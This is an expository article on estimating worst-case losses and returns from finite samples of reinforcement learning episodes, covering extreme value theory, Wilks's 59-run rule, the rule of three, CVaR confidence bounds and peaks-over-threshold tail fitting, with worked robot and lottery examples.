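# Estimating worst-case and best-case returns from finite samples for safety margins

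## Returns, losses and the limits to be estimated

Suppose a team has trained a robot by trial and error, then run it for 1,000 practice episodes and recorded the total damage in each. The largest total is 30 units, and anything above 50 would be unacceptable. The team now plans a million more episodes, and the designer must estimate how bad the worst one could be. The practice totals alone are not enough to determine this, because the worst damage may come from an event that occurs only once in a million episodes.

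Statisticians have worked on this kind of problem for about a century, under the name of extreme value theory. Leonard Tippett, who worked for the British cotton industry, noticed that the weakest fibre determines the strength of a thread, and in 1928 he and R. A. Fisher published the forms that the distribution of extremes in large samples can take. Hydrologists now use the theory for floods, and insurers use it for large claims. Designers of learning agents need it because many safety methods require a number that experience only partly reveals, such as the largest reward an environment can give, the best score any agent could reach, or the average of the worst losses.

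### From rewards to losses

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards. At each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a can-collecting robot that receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each available action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, such as a game or a trip through a maze.

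The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If the reward is 1 at every step forever, the discounted return is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. A cap on the reward at each step therefore also caps the return. With the same γ, if no reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 100.

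The same policy can produce different returns, because the environment and often the agent's own choices are partly random. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy with a high average return. Safety work focuses on the bad end of the return distribution, which is easier to describe in terms of losses. A loss is the negative of a return, or a total of costs where the designer counts costs separately. The worst case is then always in the upper tail of the loss distribution.

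Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, use this convention, and their two measures of the tail are the usual ones. The quantile at level α is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with probability at least α. If the 0.99 quantile is 12, then at least 99 episodes in 100 lose 12 or less. How much the remaining episode loses makes no difference to the quantile, which is a serious defect if that episode is the one that destroys the robot. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, repairs this by averaging all the quantiles q above level α:

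CVaR at level α = 1/(1 − α) × the integral of q(β) for β from α to 1

CVaR at level α is the mean loss within the worst 1 − α of outcomes. For a log of 1,000 episodes, the obvious estimate of CVaR at level 0.99 is the mean of the ten largest losses. At level 0.999 it is the single largest loss, and at higher levels the worst 1 − α of outcomes amounts to less than one episode, so there is nothing to average. CVaR is also awkward to train on. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that the CVaR of a return depends on the whole course of an episode, so an agent cannot compute it step by step from the original states as it can an expected return.

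Conventions differ between papers, so the signs need checking in each one. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) treats the outcome as a payoff, so its CVaR is the mean of the lowest fraction α of returns, which the agent tries to maximize. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) works with costs, but α is the fraction of bad outcomes to average in one formula and the fraction to leave out two formulas later. With α = 0.05, the earlier formula averages the worst 5% of outcomes and the later one averages the worst 95%. The convention of Pérez Mendoza and Godin, which uses losses and defines α as the fraction left out, has the advantage that a higher α always looks further into the tail.

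### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A designer who refers to "the worst case" or "the best possible score" may mean any of four quantities. The sample maximum is the largest of the n observed values. The endpoint is the upper limit of the distribution of returns (or losses) under one policy, and it may be infinite. The maximum achievable return is the highest expected return any policy could reach in the environment. The reward range is the interval from the smallest to the largest reward the environment can give in one step.

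Only the sample maximum can be read directly from the log. The sample maximum and the endpoint depend on the policy, while the maximum achievable return and the reward range are properties of the environment. The maximum achievable return is the mean return of the best policy, so a lucky episode under a poor policy can easily exceed it.

A lottery shows how far apart the four can be. Each episode has ten steps, and at each step the agent takes a safe action, buys a ticket or sells one. The safe action always pays 1. Buying costs 1, except that one ticket in 100,000 wins 50,000. Selling earns 1, except that one time in 100,000 the agent pays out 50,000. The reward range therefore runs from −50,000 to 50,000. The maximum achievable return is 10, because no action has a higher average reward than the safe one. The table shows the results for an agent that always takes the same action.

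| Policy | Expected return | Usual log of 1,000 episodes | Largest possible return | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 10 | a return of 10 every time | 10 | −10 |
| Always buy | about −5 | a return of −10 every time | 500,000 | 10 |
| Always sell | about 5 | a return of 10 every time | 10 | 500,000 |

"Usual" here means with a probability of about 90%, which is the chance that none of the 10,000 tickets in 1,000 episodes wins. For the ticket buyer, then, the largest return on record is normally −10, the endpoint of the return distribution is 500,000, and the maximum achievable return is 10, so none of these can be substituted for another.

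The seller is the case that matters for safety. It can lose half a million, but nine times in ten its log is identical to that of the safe policy, which can never lose anything. No statistical method could tell the two policies apart from that log. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as knowing that the agent sells lottery tickets.

The seller also shows what separates a quantile from CVaR. Its 0.99 quantile is −10, the same as for the safe policy, because far fewer than one episode in a hundred contains a payout. Its true CVaR at level 0.99 is about 490. (A common shortcut defines CVaR as the mean loss given that the loss is at or above the quantile. Here every episode meets that condition, and the shortcut gives the plain average loss of about −5. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state it only for continuous distributions, where it is correct.)

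Mistaking luck for achievable return also leads to poor decisions in practice. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a small gambling task in which one action always returns 1 and two others sometimes end well but lose on average. The paper tests a Decision Transformer, a model that learns which actions went with which returns and, given a target return, picks the actions that went with it. With a target of 1, such a model gambles a third of the time, because a third of the episodes that returned 1 did so by luck, and its average return is −0.17. In the paper's experiments, the best average return from this approach was −0.02 over all targets. A method that estimates the expected return of each action reached 1.0, the most any policy can average. The imitation fails even with infinite data, because selecting the episodes that went well leaves out all the times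 the same gamble went badly.

Software gives limited help with finding the reward range, even though this looks like the easiest of the four to find because somebody wrote the reward function. Gym, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, had an attribute for the minimum and maximum possible rewards, but its default range was minus infinity to plus infinity. Its successor, Gymnasium, kept the default, but its documentation for the *Env* class described the attribute as the range of rewards "over an episode", which sounds like a range of returns. According to Gymnasium's *Release Notes* (2024), the developers marked the attribute for removal in July 2023, and the current documentation no longer lists it. A designer who needs the range has to work it out from the environment's code or estimate it from observed rewards.

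Even a correct reward range may give only a loose bound on the losses of a given policy. In the lottery, ten steps at −50,000 each bound the loss at 500,000. This bound is exact for the seller but too loose to be useful for the safe policy, whose loss is always −10.

### Three example distributions

The lottery is deliberately extreme. Three smoother loss distributions make better running examples, and they cover the main ways a tail can behave. The uniform distribution on 0 to 1 makes all values in that interval equally likely. In the exponential distribution with mean 1, the probability of a loss above x is e^(−x). In the Pareto distribution used here, that probability is 1/x² for x above 1. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, derive the tail formulas for the exponential and the Pareto. Those for the uniform take one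 line of arithmetic.

| Loss distribution | Mean | 0.99 quantile | CVaR at 0.99 | 0.999 quantile | 0.999999 quantile | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 | infinite |
| Pareto, 1/x² | 2 | 10 | 20 | 31.6 | 1,000 | infinite |

For the exponential, CVaR is always the quantile plus 1, so a loss that passes a high level exceeds it by 1 on average. For this Pareto, CVaR is always twice the quantile, so the average excess grows with the level. This Pareto also has infinite variance, which rules out any safety rule of the form "the mean plus six standard deviations". Extreme value theory summarizes such differences in one number, the shape parameter ξ of the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), which statisticians fit to losses above a high threshold. The value of ξ is −1 for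 the uniform, 0 for the exponential and ½ for this Pareto. A tail with positive ξ is called heavy.

The robot's largest loss in 1,000 episodes was 30. If we roughly guess that one episode in a thousand loses more than 30, and rescale each of the three distributions to match, the loss that one episode in a million exceeds is 30.03 for the uniform, 60 for the exponential and about 950 for the Pareto. The team's limit was 50, so over the next million episodes it should expect no violations under the uniform, about 10 under the exponential and about 360 under the Pareto.

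These three distributions would be easy to tell apart from a full log of 1,000 losses, because they differ in the middle as well as in the tail. With real losses, though, the tail need not continue the pattern of the middle. For example, routine scrapes may follow one distribution and collisions another, and a thousand episodes may include many scrapes but no collisions.

### Safety margins and where the numbers go

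A safety margin is the distance between an estimated extreme and the limit that a system must not cross. If the designer uses the sample maximum as the estimate, the robot's margin is 20. The margin measured from the one-in-a-million loss is still about 20 if the tail is uniform, but it is −10 if the tail is exponential and about −900 if it is Pareto.

Nuclear engineers have argued over the term "safety margin" for decades. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Definition of Generalized Concepts of Safety Margins* (2005) calls it "fuzzy", because engineers use it both for the distance from a predicted value to the regulatory limit and for the distance from that limit to the point where a barrier actually fails. Estimates of extreme losses bear on the first distance. According to the note, once an analysis covers every credible accident rather than a chosen list, some scenarios will exceed any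 limit, so the analyst has to ask how often that happens before a margin means anything. The same applies to learning agents. When an agent's loss has an infinite endpoint, "a margin of 20" is incomplete until it also specifies how rare a loss it covers, as in "a margin of 20 below the limit for the one-in-a-million loss", which can be checked.

Safety designs use these numbers in several places. A penalty for forbidden behaviour has to outweigh anything the agent could gain from it, so the size of the penalty depends on the reward range. A risk constraint, as used in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keeps the CVaR of an agent's summed costs below a limit. Regret is the maximum achievable return minus the policy's expected return, so estimating it requires an estimate of the best policy's return, even though that policy may never have been run.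 A release decision rests on a forecast of how badly a model could fail in use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced AI models, commits signatories to build a safety margin into that decision. The margin has to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that missed some of its capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. The code sets no figure for the margin, which need only be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

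An estimate used for any of these purposes can fail for three reasons. The designer may have too few observations, the assumed shape of the tail may be wrong, or the distribution may change after the measurement because the environment shifts or the agent keeps learning.

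## What the largest observed loss guarantees without assumptions

Some guarantees about future losses hold for any tail shape. They require only n independent observations from one distribution, which for a learning agent means a fixed policy in an unchanging environment. They bound how often later losses will exceed the largest one on record, but not by how much.

### How often a new loss exceeds the old maximum

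Suppose the losses are continuous, so that no two are equal. If we add the next loss to the n in the log, we have n + 1 values from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The next loss therefore exceeds the sample maximum with probability 1/(n + 1). For the robot with 1,000 practice episodes, that is 1 in 1,001. (Where ties are possible, the probability can only be lower.)

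By the same argument, the largest of n + m losses is among the m new ones with probability m/(n + m). After 1,000 practice episodes, there is therefore a 99.9% chance that a million further episodes will include one worse than all of the practice episodes. On average, about 999 of them will be worse. These numbers are the same whether losses follow a uniform, exponential or Pareto distribution.

They are also averages over all the logs the team could have recorded. If the practice episodes happened to be mild, later episodes will exceed the practice maximum far more often than once in a thousand.

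### Tolerance limits and the 59-run rule

The statistician Samuel Wilks showed in 1941 how to allow for such luck. Let q be the share of outcomes that the sample maximum should cover. The maximum falls short only if all n observations lie below the q quantile, and the probability of that is at most qⁿ. To have confidence C that the maximum covers a share q, we need

1 − qⁿ ≥ C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C)/ln q

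Confidence of 95% means the statement is correct for at least 95% of the logs that could have arisen. At 95% confidence, n is roughly 3/(1 − q).

| Share of outcomes to cover | Observations needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.9999% | about 3 million |

The robot's 1,000 episodes give 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of episodes lose no more than the recorded maximum of 30. As many as 3,000 of the next million episodes could still lose more than 30.

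Nuclear engineers rely on this result. They simulate an accident, such as a large break in a cooling pipe, draw the uncertain inputs at random for each run, and record the peak temperature of the metal around the fuel. The highest temperature from 59 runs is a "95/95" limit, meaning that with 95% confidence it covers 95% of outcomes. *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools*, an article from Sandia National Laboratories, attributes the method's recent popularity in the industry to its simplicity and its fit with existing regulation. The method also saves a lot of computing. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2014) compared Wilks's limit with a direct simulation of 3,500 cases, which took two weeks on a cluster of 14 PCs.

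Some engineers have criticized the 59-run limit as too high, and others as too low. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks’ One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, warn that it tends to overshoot the 95th percentile substantially. This follows from the 1/(n + 1) rule, since the maximum of 59 runs covers 98.3% of outcomes on average. Pal and Makai (2004), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the analysis can easily produce a higher limit. Another 59 runs would have exactly a one-half chance of doing so.

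Both criticisms are right, because 95/95 is a claim about a quantile, not the hottest possible outcome. It is also fairly weak. If a reactor design exceeds its temperature limit in 1% of possible cases, there is a 55% chance that none of 59 runs will exceed it. Pal and Makai recommend the sign test, which fixes the limit in advance and counts the runs on each side of it.

### When no failure has occurred

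The simplest such count is zero failures in n runs. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this at least a 5% chance is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. The rule of three therefore sets the 95% upper limit on the failure probability at 3/n after n clean runs.

Doctors know the rule from *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), which credits it to Hanley and recommends it for n above 30. They wrote it for surgeons who had reported no deaths, or even no complications, in a series of keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without severing a bile duct can claim only that the true rate of this injury is probably below 3%.

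The robot has never lost more than 50 units in 1,000 episodes, so the upper limit on the probability of a violation is 0.3% per episode, or about 3,000 violations in the next million episodes. The three tail models in the previous section predicted none, about 10 and about 360. The model-free limit is much higher because it has to hold for every distribution, including those in which violations are unrelated to the routine losses. The team would need three million episodes without a violation to lower the limit to one in a million.

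*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule also becomes too pessimistic when someone adds up several of its limits. Suppose the team tracks ten kinds of failure and sees none of them in 1,000 episodes. Adding ten limits of 0.3% gives 3%. If the team instead treats "any of the ten" as a single kind of failure, the limit from the same episodes is 0.3%.

### Why no log limits the size of the next extreme

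A loss with a probability below 3/n can still dominate the average if it is large enough. If we change any loss distribution so that the loss is some huge value L with probability 1/(10n), a log of n observations has a (1 − 1/(10n))ⁿ, or about 90%, chance of containing no loss of L. Such a log is indistinguishable from one drawn from the original distribution. The ticket seller in the previous section, whose log usually shows no payout, is an example.

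Suppose a formula turns any log into a finite upper limit on the endpoint, correct with 95% confidence for every distribution. Its answers for logs from the original distribution are finite, so nearly all of them fall below some number B. If we choose L larger than B, the changed distribution has an endpoint of at least L, but about 90% of its logs look like the original ones, and for nearly all of those the formula gives a limit below B. The formula is therefore correct for only about 10% of logs from the changed distribution.

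A formula for bounding the mean fails in the same way. If losses are never negative, the rare loss makes the mean at least L/(10n), which exceeds B whenever L is above 10n × B. CVaR is never smaller than the mean, so a formula for CVaR fails too. Collecting more data does not help, because for any n the loss can be rare enough and large enough to cause this failure.

Bahadur and Savage published the result for the mean in 1956. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a short proof of a stronger conclusion for outcomes with no bound in either direction. For any number y, we can add an outcome to the original distribution that is so rare that almost no log contains it, and so extreme that the new mean is exactly y. A valid 95% interval must contain y for at least 95% of logs from the changed distribution, and therefore for almost the same share of logs from the original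 one. Since this holds for every y, the expected length of the interval is infinite.

### Limits on the mean when the largest loss is known

The argument no longer holds if L cannot exceed a known bound b. A known lower bound is not enough. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) studies outcomes that are never negative but can be arbitrarily large. Its tests give a lower confidence limit on the mean, but an upper one would require an upper bound on the outcomes. If the robot's damage is never negative but has no upper bound, its team could establish that the mean damage is at least 2 units, but never that it is at most 20.

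Suppose the robot and everything within its reach are worth 10,000 units in total, so that b = 10,000. For losses between 0 and b, Hoeffding's inequality gives this upper limit on the mean with confidence 1 − δ:

sample mean + b × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the added term is 3.9% of b, or 387 units. No recorded loss is above 30, so the sample mean is at most 30 and almost all of the limit comes from b.

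Gaffke proposed a much sharper method in 2005, which Vlassis and Thomas have now proved valid. To find an upper limit, the method adds one imaginary loss of size b to the log, then averages the n + 1 values using random weights that sum to 1, with all such weightings equally likely. The limit is the 95th percentile of these random averages. If every recorded loss is zero, the limit is about 3b/n, which is the rule of three multiplied by b. For the robot, it lies between 30 and 60 units, whatever the other 999 losses were. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, compared Gaffke's interval with several others in simulations and found it the shortest every time. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) applies Gaffke's method to outcomes that take only a few known values, such as grades on a damage scale.

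No valid method could do much better for the robot. If one episode in 335 lost the full 10,000 units, these losses alone would add 30 units to the mean, but slightly more than 5% of logs would contain no such episode. A method that always gave less than about 30 after a log without such an episode would therefore be wrong too often. If b were a million, the figure would be about 3,000.

### Limits on CVaR

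Estimating CVaR takes more data than estimating the mean, because only ten of 1,000 episodes fall in the worst 1%. Brown showed in 2007 that for bounded losses the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes in this tail. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) refines his result by replacing the full range of losses under the square root with the CVaR itself, which is often much smaller. Even so, with ten tail observations and 95% confidence, the refined bound on the error is larger than the entire range of losses.

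Thomas and Learned-Miller took a different route in 2019, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(x) be the true probability of a loss of at most x, and let Fₙ(x) be the share of recorded losses that are at most x. With confidence 1 − δ, where δ is at most ½, the inequality guarantees for all x at once that

F(x) ≥ Fₙ(x) − ε, with ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The worst distribution that satisfies this takes a probability of ε away from the smallest recorded losses and places it at b. The CVaR of that distribution is a valid upper limit on the true CVaR. Thomas and Learned-Miller write the limit as a weighted sum of the sorted losses, and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) derives an equivalent limit in a simpler form. (Anyone who implements the 2019 version should also read Thomas (2020), in *Concentration Inequalities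 for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*. The original defines CVaR with the quantile levels reversed, although the later formulas are unaffected.)

For n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, ε is 3.9%. The worst 1% of outcomes lies entirely within the probability placed at b, so the upper limit on CVaR at level 0.99 is b, the same as with no data. The limit first drops below b at about 15,000 episodes. After a million episodes, ε is 0.12%, which is still 12% of the worst 1%. The robot's limit would therefore be at least 1,220 units even if no episode had lost more than 30.

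Part of this weakness comes from the DKW inequality, which covers the whole distribution at once when only the tail matters. Wilks's argument does better here. With 95% confidence, at most 0.3% of episodes exceed the sample maximum. In the worst case, all of these lose b, and the rest of the worst 1% lose no more than the maximum:

CVaR at level 0.99 ≤ 0.3 × b + 0.7 × sample maximum

For the robot, this bound is about 3,010 units instead of 10,000. It is close to the best possible, because if one episode in 335 lost 10,000 units, the CVaR would be at least 2,985, and more than 5% of logs would contain no such episode.

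Some limits on CVaR, such as those in *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018), don't require a known bound on losses. They instead assume that the tail falls off at least as fast as that of a normal or an exponential distribution. This assumption excludes the Pareto distribution and is as hard to check from the log as a bound on losses.

### Why the sample maximum cannot replace the bound

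If b is unknown, replacing it with the largest recorded loss gives a much lower limit on CVaR, but that limit isn't guaranteed because larger losses may be possible. With b = 30, the DKW limit on the robot's CVaR is 30.

If the ticket seller uses the sample maximum as the bound, a log with no payouts, which is the usual case, gives an upper limit of −10 on CVaR at level 0.99, while the true value is about 490. The limit is correct only when the log includes a payout, so its confidence is about 10%, not 95%. With the true bound of 500,000, the limit based on Wilks's argument is valid, but at about 150,000 it is some 300 times the true value.

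Neither number is much use for setting a safety margin, but the invalid one is more dangerous because it looks precise. It is most misleading when the log contains no disasters, which is when a team is most likely to go ahead. Using two or ten times the largest observed loss has the same flaw, since L can be larger than any multiple. A designer who has no bound on the loss from physics, contracts or the reward code has to assume something about the tail and extrapolate.

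### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

The same limits matter when a team wants to predict a new policy's performance before running it. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) compute a lower confidence limit on the new policy's expected return from episodes that older policies generated. They use known limits on the return to rescale every return to between 0 and 1, then multiply each one by the probability of the episode's actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. The average of these weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, but individual weighted returns can be huge if the new policy favours actions that the old one rarely took.

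The paper tests this on a version of mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The largest of 100,000 weighted returns was about 316, but the largest possible was about 10^9.4, or 2.5 billion. The sample mean was 0.191. The 95% lower limits differed enormously:

| Method | Lower limit on expected return |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the full range | −5,831,000 |
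| Empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the range and the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the sorted values | 0.055 |
| Thomas and colleagues' method | 0.154 |

Since the rescaled return cannot be below zero, the Hoeffding and Bernstein limits are useless here. Anderson's inequality, which is based on DKW, needs only the largest observed value, not the largest possible one. Thomas and colleagues cap every weighted return at a threshold, about 100 in this case, chosen using a separate twentieth of the data. This is legitimate because capping can only lower the mean, so a lower limit on the capped mean is also a lower limit on the true one. For an upper limit on a loss, cutting off the upper tail is the mistake in the ticket seller example.

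The method still needs a known floor for the return, or equivalently a known largest loss. In the paper's other test, on simulated online advertising, the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, so the floor is zero by definition. A robot that can damage things has no obvious floor. If its team used the worst recorded return, a later episode could fall below it, and the proof would no longer apply.

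*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, a follow-up by the same researchers, extends the evaluation method to choosing policies. The user sets a minimum expected return and a probability δ, and the algorithm proposes a policy whose expected return falls below that minimum with probability at most δ. With a minimum of 4 and enough data, the algorithm could correctly propose the ticket seller, whose expected return is about 5, even though its worst episode loses 500,000.

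Choosing a policy and measuring it on the same data can also make it look better than it is, because the candidate that looks best is often partly lucky. Generalization bounds correct for this by limiting the gap between a policy's performance on the data that shaped it and its expected performance on new data. Many of them assume independent observations, but successive steps of an episode depend on each other. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this dependence through the mixing time, roughly the number of steps after which the agent's starting state no longer matters. The paper obtains informative guarantees for Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used training algorithm, on several continuous control tasks. However, the mixing time is hard to estimate from a log. If the agent rarely enters or leaves some part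 of the environment, a short log may never include that part, and the estimated mixing time will then be too short.

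## Fitting a tail model and extrapolating beyond the sample

A designer with no bound on the loss can still extrapolate by assuming that larger losses continue the pattern of the largest ones in the log. Extreme value theory shows that, under a mild condition, a two-parameter family of curves approximates the far tail of almost any continuous distribution, so the designer can estimate two numbers instead of guessing a whole distribution. But small errors in one of them, the shape parameter ξ, cause very large errors in estimates far beyond the data.

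### The limit for the largest value

Let M be the largest of n independent losses from one distribution. As n grows, M drifts towards the endpoint, so its distribution can only settle down if we shift and rescale it. Suppose there are numbers aₙ > 0 and bₙ for which

P((M − bₙ)/aₙ ≤ x) → H(x) as n → ∞

and H is not concentrated on a single value. By the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, H must then have the following form, apart from a further shift and rescaling:

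H(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)), where 1 + ξx > 0

At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)). This family is the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution. Its members are called Weibull when ξ is negative, Gumbel when it is zero and Fréchet when it is positive. Gnedenko later derived Fisher and Tippett's result more rigorously, as Smith and Weissman recount in their draft textbook *Extreme Values*.

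The three example distributions from the first section give one case of each type:

| Loss distribution | Rescaled maximum | Limit H(x) | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | n(M − 1) | e^x for x < 0 | −1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | M − ln n | exp(−e^(−x)) | 0 |
| Pareto, 1/x² | M/√n | exp(−1/x²) for x > 0 | ½ |

The rescaling shows how fast the extremes grow. Going from a thousand losses to a million typically multiplies the Pareto maximum by about 32 and adds 6.9 to the exponential maximum. The uniform maximum barely moves, because at a thousand losses it is already within about 0.001 of the endpoint.

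The theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists, but Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, notes that the condition he needs holds for "all common continuous distribution functions". A distribution with a known formula is simple to check using r(x), the probability of a loss above x divided by the probability density at x. If the slope of r converges to ξ as x approaches the endpoint, the limit exists and has that ξ. For the uniform r(x) is 1 − x, for the exponential it is 1, and for the Pareto it is x/2, so the slopes are −1, 0 and ½. Such sufficient conditions go back to von Mises in 1936 (Bingham and Ostaszewski, 2020, *Extremes and regular variation*).

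There are exceptions. If the probability of a loss above x falls only like 1/ln x, the tail is too heavy for any rescaling of the maximum to give a limiting curve. Discrete losses can also be exceptions. The ticket seller has a tiny probability of losing exactly 500,000, the largest possible amount, so for large enough n the maximum is almost certainly 500,000 and there is no limiting curve to fit.

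### The limit for exceedances

Fitting a GEV distribution to block maxima wastes data. If the robot's team split its 1,000 episodes into 20 blocks of 50 and kept only the largest loss from each, it would have just 20 numbers to fit, and it would discard a block's second-largest loss even if that loss was among the worst in the whole log. The team could instead keep every loss above a high threshold u and model the excess, the amount by which the loss exceeds u.

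The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem covers this case. As u rises towards the endpoint, the distribution of the excess gets closer and closer to a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

P(loss − u > y, given loss > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

At ξ = 0 the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/σ). The scale σ depends on the threshold, but ξ does not. Smith and Weissman explain that this limit holds exactly when the limit for maxima holds, with the same ξ.

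For the three examples, the GPD is exact above any threshold u within their range. Its scale σ is 1 − u for the uniform, 1 for the exponential, and u/2 for the Pareto. If a GPD with scale σ fits above u, then a GPD with the same ξ and scale σ + ξ(v − u) fits above any higher threshold v. Estimates of ξ from several thresholds should therefore agree, and the designer can check whether they do.

For other distributions the approximation can improve very slowly. The normal distribution has ξ = 0 in the limit, but Belzile and Davison (2026) point out in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* that convergence is so slow that ξ is negative for all practical purposes. The slope of r is −0.13 at the normal's 0.99 quantile, −0.08 at the 0.999 quantile and still −0.04 at the one-in-a-million level. A GPD with the local scale and shape at the 0.99 quantile has an endpoint at 5.3 standard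 deviations, though the normal distribution has none. This GPD is a good approximation far into the tail, since a normal loss exceeds 5.3 standard deviations only about once in 15 million episodes, but it would be wrong to treat 5.3 as an absolute bound.

### Peaks over threshold, step by step

Statisticians call the whole procedure peaks over threshold. Suppose the robot's team applies it to the 1,000 logged episodes, in which the largest loss was 30.

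**Choose a threshold.** The team picks u = 12, which 100 of the 1,000 episodes exceed. (How to choose it well is a problem of its own, discussed below.)

The theory assumes that the collected exceedances are independent. Episode totals usually meet this assumption if each episode starts afresh. Damage readings taken at every step don't, because one fall may produce ten high readings in a row. The traditional remedy is to keep only the highest reading in each cluster.

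**Fit the GPD.** Maximum likelihood picks the ξ and σ that make the observed excesses y₁, …, yₖ most probable, by maximizing

−k ln σ − (1 + 1/ξ) × the sum of ln(1 + ξyᵢ/σ)

The best-fitting ξ and σ have no closed formula, but a computer can find them easily by searching over one number, τ = ξ/σ. For a given τ, the best ξ is the average of ln(1 + τyᵢ). The usual standard errors are valid only when ξ is above −½, so they don't apply to the uniform distribution.

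The method of moments is quicker. Pérez Mendoza and Godin use it because a training algorithm can differentiate it easily, a use that belongs to a later section. With ȳ for the mean excess and s² for the variance of the excesses, the estimates are

ξ = ½(1 − ȳ²/s²) and σ = ½ȳ(1 + ȳ²/s²)

The moment formula for ξ always gives a value below ½. When the true ξ is ½ or more, the variance is infinite, but the sample variance is still finite, so the method underestimates how heavy the tail is. This error makes a safety margin too small, so a moment estimate just below ½ is a warning that the true tail may be heavier.

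Say that maximum likelihood gives the robot's team ξ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

A quantile-quantile plot checks the fit by comparing the sorted losses with the values the fitted GPD predicts for them. Here the predicted values are about 16 for the tenth-largest loss, 24 for the second-largest and 30 for the largest. If the middle of the plot bends away from a straight line, the threshold is probably too low. The top point is much less informative. Even if the fitted model were exactly right, the largest of 100 exceedances would fall between about 20 and 136 in 95% of logs, so a maximum of 30 on the line is weak support for the model.

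**Extrapolate.** Let s be the number of times rarer the event of interest is than passing the threshold. The robot passes u in one episode in ten, so s is 100 for a one-in-a-thousand loss. The quantile is

q = u + (σ/ξ)(s^ξ − 1), or u + σ ln s when ξ = 0

The condition behind both limit theorems is that quantiles eventually grow in this way. For the robot, the one-in-a-thousand loss is 12 + 2 × (10 − 1) = 30. For the one-in-a-million loss, s is 100,000 and the loss is about 642. Under the same model, the chance of a loss above the team's limit of 50 is one in 4,000, or about 250 violations in the next million episodes.

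CVaR is the quantile plus the average excess beyond it:

CVaR = q + (σ + ξ(q − u))/(1 − ξ)

At level 0.999 this gives 30 + 20 = 50, whereas the average of the worst 0.1% of the log is the largest loss, 30. The formula is valid only if ξ is below 1. If ξ is 1 or more, the tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, and so is the CVaR at every level.

When ξ is negative, the fitted tail ends at u − σ/ξ. For example, if σ = 1 and ξ = −0.2, the endpoint is 5 units above the threshold u.

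### The uncertainty of the shape parameter

For large samples, the maximum likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of exceedances. The robot's team estimates ξ = 0.5 from 100 exceedances, so the standard error is 0.15 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. The level exceeded 100 times less often than the threshold is 7.6 scale units above the threshold if ξ = 0.2 and 48.5 above it if ξ = 0.8.

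The real range is a little narrower, because errors in σ partly offset errors in ξ. When the team overestimates how heavy the tail is, it usually also underestimates the scale. Refitting σ gives about 1.2 with ξ fixed at 0.2, and about 0.8 with ξ fixed at 0.8. The table uses these refitted scales.

| ξ | One-in-a-thousand loss | CVaR at 0.999 | One-in-a-million loss | Losses above 50 per million episodes |
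|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21 | 25 | 66 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 642 | 250 |
| 0.8 | 51 | 210 | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |

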